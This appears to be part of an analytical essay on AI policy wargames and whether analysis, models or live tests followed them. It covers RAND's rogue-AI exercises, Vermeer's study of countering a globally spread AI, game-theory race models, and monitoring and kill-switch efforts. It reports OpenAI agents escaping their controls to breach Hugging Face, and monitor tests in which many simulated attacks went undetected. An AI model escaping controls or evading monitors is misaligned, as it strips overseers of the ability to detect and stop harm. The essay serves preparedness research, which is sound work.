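Intelligence Rising, a game by researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities, gives players more influence over events. Usually, two teams represent governments and two represent technology companies, all trying to develop very powerful AI. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort, without knowing what the others have done. Teams may keep their moves secret. A facilitator works out the results using scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and soft power. The game fits Perla and Branting's definition of a wargame much better than RAND's format does, although the organisers call it a tabletop exercise.

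*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Its evidence is mainly the experience of three facilitators. After each game, the facilitator could fill in a form describing the main events and rating how strongly 11 themes had featured, but forms exist for only 17 games. The three facilitators reread their own forms, separately listed their answers to three questions and then grouped the answers together. A fourth author, who had not facilitated any of the games, led the process.

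In the AI tabletop exercises, companies generally raced each other and often told governments that safety was a priority while neglecting it internally. Teams usually formed blocs by country, and spying was widespread. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation, but international agreements were hard to reach. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. Interruptions to the supply of computer chips slowed progress but didn't stop it.

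Some of these findings reflect players' choices, while others depend largely on the rules and the facilitator. Players chose to neglect safety, so an analyst could compare their choices with the share of staff and computing power that real companies give to safety research. How far a chip shortage slows progress depends on the game's adjudication, so a model based on actual chip supplies would be a better test than another game.

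The facilitators had also helped to design the game and write the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pushed the stories in particular directions, and that the three facilitators' views were not independent because they regularly exchanged lessons. The facilitators also differed in how they decided some important matters, including whether an advanced AI system was safe.

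The players came mostly from groups with an interest in AI. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone with expertise in AI or in training for the field, and five took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people are especially concerned about risks from AI. Their background made the players better informed, but it may also have led them to expect a dangerous race. Repeating the game with diplomats or company managers would show whether the patterns depend on players with this background.

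The reports from the three series give analysts different amounts to work with.

| Series | Claims or wishes | Follow-up | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's "Day After AGI" | Mostly wishes, with a few testable claims about what influences advice | Smith and colleagues planned reruns and a synthesis, with no dates or person responsible | Combined findings; Smith and colleagues also give the mix of players in each run |
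| The three European sessions | Mostly wishes, with one claim about time lost to debate | Shamir and colleagues' summary gives priorities but no test or owner | Combined findings from the three countries |
| Intelligence Rising | Recurring patterns, some of them testable | Gruetzemacher and colleagues mentioned a forthcoming study of the game's effect on players | A list of the games and the facilitators' grouped answers |

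An easy improvement for Intelligence Rising would be to publish the 17 forms its facilitators filled in after games, with the clients' names removed. The paper frequently uses words such as "generally" and "often", and an analyst could use the forms to replace some of them with counts. The counts would describe only those 17 games, and facilitators may have been more likely to fill in a form after a memorable game.

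### What preparedness still requires

Girven describes the aim of RAND's series as "not prediction but preparedness". Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) developed much of the game Intelligence Rising. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* describes the game as a way for decision-makers to stress-test their assumptions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed it mainly for teaching and wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI.

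These are reasonable aims, and a two-hour discussion should not be criticised for failing to forecast the future. A teaching game can succeed even if nobody models its results. The organisers would still need to test what players learned, for example by giving them an unfamiliar AI crisis a few months later and comparing their decisions with those of similar people who had not played.

RAND's reports go further, because they offer governments a list of possible investments. Recommending that a government build something for an emergency implies a prediction that it would improve the response. Smith and colleagues partly recognise this. One of their research questions was which playbooks need to be "written and validated", and they planned the reruns to explore how new capabilities might or might not help.

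The reruns could show how people would use a capability if it worked perfectly, but not whether it would work. A water company could test a shutdown plan by disconnecting some of its control computers for a day and having staff operate the pumps by hand. US and Chinese officials could make a practice call on a private channel and time how long it took to reach someone with authority. Officials who had not helped write a playbook could follow it in an unfamiliar scenario while observers recorded where they got stuck. The results would set the conditions for the next tabletop exercise.

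RAND can't order most of these tests. It started the Robot Insurgency project itself and paid for it from its own income and donations. Smith and colleagues say the donors had no influence over the findings. This arrangement avoids a sponsor who wants the game to favour a particular programme, but it also means that no government office commissioned the work or has to respond to it. Some players were current officials who make policy for their agencies. RAND could ask each of those agencies to choose one question, pay for the test and name the person who will report the result.

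## What has followed AI exercises: studies, models and live tests

RAND has studied at least one of the capabilities that players asked for in Robot Insurgency. In all four runs, the players wanted to counterattack the rogue AI but weren't sure how. Smith and colleagues report that the players' ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. The month after RAND published that report, Vermeer (2025), one of its four authors, assessed pulse weapons in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, along with shutting down the global internet and using other AI programs against the rogue one. This is the closest published example in AI of an analyst picking up a question from a wargame.

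### Electromagnetic pulse weapons

An electromagnetic pulse weapon is a nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground. The pulse creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. Vermeer uses a peak field of 50,000 volts per metre. That field would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna (50,000 × 0.01) and could destroy small components connected to it. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field about tenfold, so the same antenna indoors would pick up about 50 volts. The large data centres that would be the main targets may well have this kind of protection.

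Covering a large area with a strong pulse would also take many detonations. A warhead that explodes less than 100 kilometres up can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets a weak pulse. The field exceeds 75 per cent of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. At 100,000 square kilometres per detonation, covering a tenth of the world's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land would take about 150, and covering all of it would take about 1,500. The attacker would also have to wait an unknown time between explosions for the atmosphere to recover.

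Vermeer derived the 100,000 figure from a chart in a 2010 report on pulses and the US power grid. If the true area were twice as large, covering a tenth of the world's land would still take 75 warheads, so an error of that size wouldn't make the idea practical. The pulse's effect on equipment inside real buildings is less certain, and Vermeer thinks nobody can find out without setting off a weapon. That may be too pessimistic about the individual parts. The Electric Power Research Institute has run experiments in strong artificial fields, and engineers could test a rack of servers the same way.

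Vermeer lists four conditions for using the weapons. They would have to damage enough equipment, and the United States would need enough suitable warheads and missiles. The attack would have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to keep fighting, which is doubtful if the AI has backups or shielded robots. Other nuclear powers would also have to not retaliate against what would look exactly like a nuclear attack. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, and concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

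The Robot Insurgency players would have had even more trouble justifying it. Vermeer assumes people have already established that the AI is likely to cause an imminent catastrophe. The players didn't know the AI's goals, so they couldn't have judged whether crippling their own power grid was the lesser harm.

### Shutting down the internet or fighting with AI

An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating the copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it. Interfering with the system that routes traffic would require control of nearly all the largest network providers, most of which are probably outside the United States. Turning off the system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks easier, because 12 organisations run its central servers and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the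 records, so most lookups would continue for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting everything could not be done in any useful time, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables.

A successful internet shutdown would contain the AI but not remove it, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet. Players in one run of Robot Insurgency pointed out that they would need communications the AI couldn't compromise. Vermeer's analysis makes that need more urgent, because a government that shut down the internet before it had such a system would also cut itself off.

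The last option is to release AI programs that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or find and delete it. These programs could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal capacity from scattered machines. However, a program independent enough to win might also escape human control. Vermeer thinks this option is more likely to work than the other two, but highly speculative.

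Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread around the world, that prevention is therefore essential, and that governments should plan and coordinate beforehand. The assessment is preliminary and based on published literature, with no simulation or new experiment. It covers only methods with global reach that the United States could use alone and at short notice.

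Vermeer excluded the milder options on the players' list, such as cutting power to data centres and separating networks, but suggests that these local measures would probably be better when people can identify specific targets. An analyst who wanted to help the players could study these measures first, because a government is far more likely to disconnect one data centre than to detonate 150 nuclear weapons.

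### Whether the exercises led to the study

Vermeer's study doesn't cite any exercise, so its link to them is an inference. The inference is reasonable because Vermeer co-wrote the exercise report, works in the same RAND centre and thanks two of the report's other authors, Joel Predd and Benjamin Boudreaux. One of the study's peer reviewers, Ross Gruetzemacher, co-wrote the paper on the game Intelligence Rising. But the source given for using a pulse against AI is a CNBC article from July 2025, and the description of a rogue AI draws on an earlier RAND report about the risk of human extinction, which Vermeer also co-wrote. Robot Insurgency may have had no influence on the study.

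One sentence in the study about where the question came from would have settled this. It would also help the exercise team, who could otherwise overlook results they need for the next run. Smith and colleagues planned to give future players better-developed courses of action, and Vermeer's findings could be used to write them. A player who proposed a pulse could receive a card stating the number of warheads, the doubts about shielded buildings and the risk of nuclear retaliation. If the players shut down the internet, the facilitator could take away their phones for the second turn. RAND does not appear to have published a run that uses the study this way.

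### Game theory and the race to AGI

RAND has also published mathematical models of a belief that divided the players in another exercise. In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues found that players who thought the first country to develop AGI would have a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) expressed the size of that advantage as a number in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Such a model is analysis rather than a wargame because its "players" are part of the mathematics.

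Two countries each choose either a careful approach or an accelerated one that pays less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which represents the danger from a less safe AGI. When both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. When only one accelerates, the careful country comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. Against a careful rival, a country gains by accelerating if:

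(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of being first multiplied by the value of being first instead of second. The table uses invented values, with A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.25, so the left side is 20.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff to this country if c is 10 | Payoff to this country if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates | Careful | 70 | 50 |
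| Careful | Accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, a country does better by accelerating, no matter what its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although both would get 60 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 30, each country does best by copying the other. Two careful countries then have no reason to change, but a country that suspects its rival of accelerating will accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on reliable ways to check what the other side is doing.

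The exercises already provide some evidence against the model's assumptions. The model assumes that both countries have the same view of the benefits and risks, but in Two Moonshots, people playing members of the same government disagreed about them. It also assumes that exactly one country develops AGI, whereas several teams in Intelligence Rising often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. Abraham and colleagues say future models could include differing perceptions, but they don't cite any exercise as a reason. They thank Predd for feedback, so the visible connection to the exercises is personal, as with Vermeer's study.

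In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) built a longer series of models of the same race between the United States and China. In the simplest model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then added powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, each of which made the rivalry less stable. Adding risks to the model that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control of AI, could create conditions for cooperation. RAND's summary compares the work with the use of game theory in the early nuclear age and doesn't mention the exercises.

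Connecting the models and exercises would be fairly cheap. RAND could run Two Moonshots again and tell half the groups that inspectors would reliably detect a Chinese attempt to accelerate. It could also ask all the players beforehand how large they thought the first-mover advantage and the dangers were. According to the model, reliable inspection should make the most difference to players who think the dangers outweigh what a country gains by accelerating. If those players still wanted to race, the analysts would have found something the model lacks, perhaps pressure from voters or companies.

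### The AI 2027 exercise and its forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems speed up AI research and soon surpass people. According to its *About Us* page, more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people informed the scenario. The project has now run more than 30 exercises. Players have included researchers from leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists.

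The exercise lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. In the scenario, it starts in April 2027, when a US company has just built an AI that programs better than any person and China has stolen a copy. The organisers chose that date because it is the last point at which the scenario feels to them anything like a robust prediction. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves. Most runs end with the development of AI far more capable than people. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war.

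The organisers say, plausibly, that the exercise has helped their own thinking, but outsiders can't see which parts of the scenario changed as a result. New runs are also poor evidence for the scenario, because they all begin with the race and the theft already in place and so can't show whether those events are likely. The organisers could publish a count of how the runs ended and what the main players had decided. Without one, readers can't tell whether "Sometimes Taiwan gets invaded" describes three runs out of 30 or fifteen.

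The AI Futures Project also has a mathematical forecasting model, and there is little sign that play has changed it. The model predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In early 2026 the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved the middle of his forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's listed reasons included data from recently released AI models and a new version of measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the programming tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they take a person. The project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports slightly earlier dates again, along with better modelling and evidence.

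This division of work is sensible because a dozen players can't find out how quickly AI is learning to program, and a forecast of programming ability doesn't show how a president would respond. But players' decisions could inform the forecast. If players often agree to pause AI development, for instance, an analyst could run the model with and without a six-month pause. The forecast should also inform the exercise. Kokotajlo estimated that the Automated Coder would arrive more than a year after the exercise's starting date for a similar AI, which gives the organisers a reason to try a later start with different politics and technology.

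In other versions of the project's exercise, either the US or the Chinese government is unusually worried about AI and seeks an international pause. In one run of each, the players secured a pause when the United States led the effort, but the AIs took over when China led it. One run of each proves little about either country, but whether the outcome depends on which country leads is a good question to explore.

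Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes how the group, which works on the future welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the AI 2027 exercise. It first ran the exercise unchanged to learn how it worked. It then wrote a scenario about farming and animal welfare, played it at a conference, and revised it for 19 leaders of the animal movement who met in Warsaw in September 2025. They found that governments in the game, when threatened with war, cared about cheap, reliable food and ignored campaigns for animals.

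One player was struck that both animal-welfare games had ended with the United States and China close to war. The similar endings are less informative than they look, because Sentient Futures had built both games from an exercise about a race between those two countries. The organisers say that next time they would focus players more on animals and less on the race. This would be a useful check, because the finding that food security overrode animal welfare would be more convincing if it also held without a looming war.

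### CISA's exercises and playbook

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) planned from the beginning what would follow its AI exercises. It held the first in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Virginia, where officials and companies worked through a cyber incident involving an AI system. A second, in September at Scale AI's San Francisco headquarters, simulated an incident in the financial sector. About 150 people took part in the two exercises. In January 2025 CISA's partnership with industry, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. It explains what information companies can voluntarily share about attacks on AI systems and what CISA will do with that information, and it includes checklists.

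This is the clearest case of an AI exercise leading to a published product. The first exercise informed an early draft of the playbook, and the second helped to refine it. CISA's players helped to write a playbook, something players in RAND's exercises had asked for. CISA also had an advantage that RAND lacks, because it would use the result of its own exercise.

However, the people who discussed the playbook are not independent judges of whether it works. Sharing is voluntary, and a company under attack may have legal or commercial reasons to stay silent that are easy to ignore in a tabletop exercise. CISA could test the playbook by staging an incident at several companies without telling their security teams the date. It would then record how many companies reported the incident, how long they took and whether the information was good enough for another company to protect itself. No such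 trial seems to have been published.

### Cyber ranges

A fleet exercise shows whether crews can do what wargame players assumed they could. For some assumptions about AI, the nearest equivalent is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers can safely let an AI attack. The UK AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges to measure how far a model can get into a network without human help.

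Such tests are relevant to both Robot Insurgency and FlowGPT, the scenario that RAND Europe played with senior officials, because both assume that AI can carry out serious cyberattacks. If a model broke into a well-protected company network on a cyber range, that would support part of the assumption. It wouldn't show that an AI could take over water systems and factories around the world, especially if nobody had been defending the network.

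Robot Insurgency players wanted to know what they could disconnect and how quickly, which depends on defenders noticing and reacting. The institute could have a professional security team defend the network in half the runs of a test, and measure how often and how soon the team stops the attack. RAND could then use those times in a scenario instead of inventing them.

The institute is well placed to make this connection because its work with RAND Europe on the FlowGPT sessions gives it access to both ministers' assumptions and a place to test some of them. No published exercise seems to have used range results in this way. Officials might argue less about whether the danger was real if the briefing included the cost and success rate of an actual test.

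### The Hugging Face incident

The rogue agents in Robot Insurgency acted on their own, so a real incident provides better evidence about such behavior than tests on a range, where people tell the AI to attack. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident was far smaller than the attack in RAND's scenario, but it shows that agents can cross from one company's systems into another's without anyone intending it.

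Perla's later versions of the cycle include real operations as a source of evidence, and this incident led OpenAI to overhaul its response system. A monitor that reads an AI's written reasoning now alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

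That last claim is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the system, and known attacks are easier to catch than new ones. A better test would use attacks designed by people who hadn't worked on the monitor.

Analysts could also use the incident to study how victims identify an attacker, which is what RAND's players most wanted to know. A detailed timeline from both companies would show when Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, when it worked out that AI agents were responsible, and when it could rule out a person directing them. One case can't give a rate of false accusations, but it would be a more realistic starting point than a week chosen by a scenario writer. The incident was also a chance to check CISA's playbook by asking whether the companies shared the information it recommends. Axios doesn't mention the playbook, and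 no exercise organiser seems to have published a comparison with the incident.

### Stopping a model in time

Many AI exercises assume that someone can turn an AI off, or that nobody can. Designers could replace this guess in the rules with a measured shutdown time, much as the Naval War College used the Langley's landing times. No organiser seems to have done so yet.

The 30 minutes that OpenAI allows its staff is an upper limit, so it doesn't show how long they usually take or how quickly the computers stop once someone gives the order. If staff took the full half hour and the computers then needed one minute (an invented figure), the computers would account for only about 3 per cent of the delay, and making them faster would hardly help. According to Axios, OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the wait for people. An exercise could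 usefully examine how people spend the half hour, especially if pausing would interrupt something valuable.

A company can also shut down only the computers it controls. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, the agents have already spread around the world, and in the second turn of FlowGPT, a competitor has released a model that anyone can run. Even an instant shutdown wouldn't help in either case. It would matter most before the AI has spread, but RAND's scenario doesn't include a turn that early.

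MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets a customer stop one request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the agent's access to the resources it needs. This resembles the targeted shutdown that RAND's players asked for, but it works on a customer's software agents, not on robots or water pumps. MuleSoft says the shutdown works even if the agent tries to evade it, which a customer could test with an agent told to keep going. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with a valid authorisation. Governments would have to coordinate to build this into all the most advanced chips, and exercise players have found that kind of agreement difficult to reach.

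### Whether anyone would notice

People have to know that something is wrong before they can stop an AI. Robot Insurgency skips this step, because the players start with 26 people dead and an obvious attack. Tests of monitoring systems could fill this gap. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of its earlier models, Anthropic described 40 simulated attacks designed to test its monitoring. The monitor examined each attack ten times. According to Axios, it caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20, which leaves 12 that it caught in only some trials.

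These figures would change how a designer wrote a game's detection rules. If the monitor had an even chance of catching each attack in each trial, only about one attack in a thousand would have escaped all ten trials, but 20 out of 40 did. Checking again wouldn't have helped, because the misses weren't due to chance. An umpire who rolled a die for detection every turn would let patient players find almost any attack. To match Anthropic's results, the umpire would have to decide at the start that some attacks will stay hidden however often the players look. The proportions may differ for newer systems and for attacks that arise naturally.

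METR has gone further by playing the opponent. It spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This resembles a naval exercise in which the enemy commander is free to try anything. METR's results went to Anthropic, which runs the monitor and could act on them immediately. No one has yet published an AI exercise scenario based on the findings of such a test.

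### Response drills

A drill would test the people who have to act on an alarm. OpenAI's managers, for example, could send staff 20 staged alerts over three months, at different times of day and without warning. Half could come from recordings of real misbehaviour and half from harmless activity. The managers would record how many real cases the staff dismissed, how often they paused harmless work and how long they took to respond. Too many needless pauses might tempt people to dismiss alerts without looking carefully.

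Such a drill could also inform exercises for governments. In the European sessions, officials without a clear threshold spent their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. OpenAI's rule addresses a similar problem by making a pause the default if staff are still unsure after 30 minutes. A government could likewise have certain protective measures begin automatically unless ministers decide against them within a few hours. RAND Europe could try such a rule in a future session, and data from company drills would show how often such a default interrupts harmless work.

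In another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) advise governments and developers to build strong safety cultures. A surprise drill is one of the few ways to check whether a company has one. But there seems to be no public account of a government and an AI company using working systems to practise together for a loss of control, so outsiders don't know whether a minister's order would reach the right engineer.

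### The four links in each programme

The table scores each programme on whether it recorded questions, whether analysis followed, whether anyone tested the result in practice, and whether the results changed the next game. "None found" means there is no public record, but organisers may have done more in private.

| Programme | Question recorded | Analysis done | Tested in practice | Next game changed |
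|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | Partly: mostly capabilities and plans that players wanted | Partly: Vermeer studied ways to counterattack, but the link is inferred | None found | Partly: small changes between runs, with no published rerun |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | Partly: beliefs that affected players' advice | Partly: game theory covers the same beliefs, but the link is inferred | None found | None found |
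| RAND, Viral Uplift | Partly: key issues and a ranking of capabilities | None found | None found | None found |
| RAND Europe, FlowGPT | Partly: mostly preparations that officials wanted | None found | None found, though cyber ranges could test a related assumption | None found |
| Intelligence Rising | Partly: recurring patterns | Partly: facilitators compared their own notes | None found | Partly: facilitators exchanged lessons |
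| AI Futures Project | Partly: a general account of how runs ended | Partly: play informed the scenario, but the forecasts rely on other data | None found | Partly: new versions vary which government seeks a pause |
| Sentient Futures | Partly: players' reflections and lessons for campaigners | None found | None found | Yes: it rewrote the scenario and then revised the game |
| CISA | Partly: lessons went into the playbook | Partly: a playbook, without modelling | None found | Yes: the second exercise refined the draft that followed the first |
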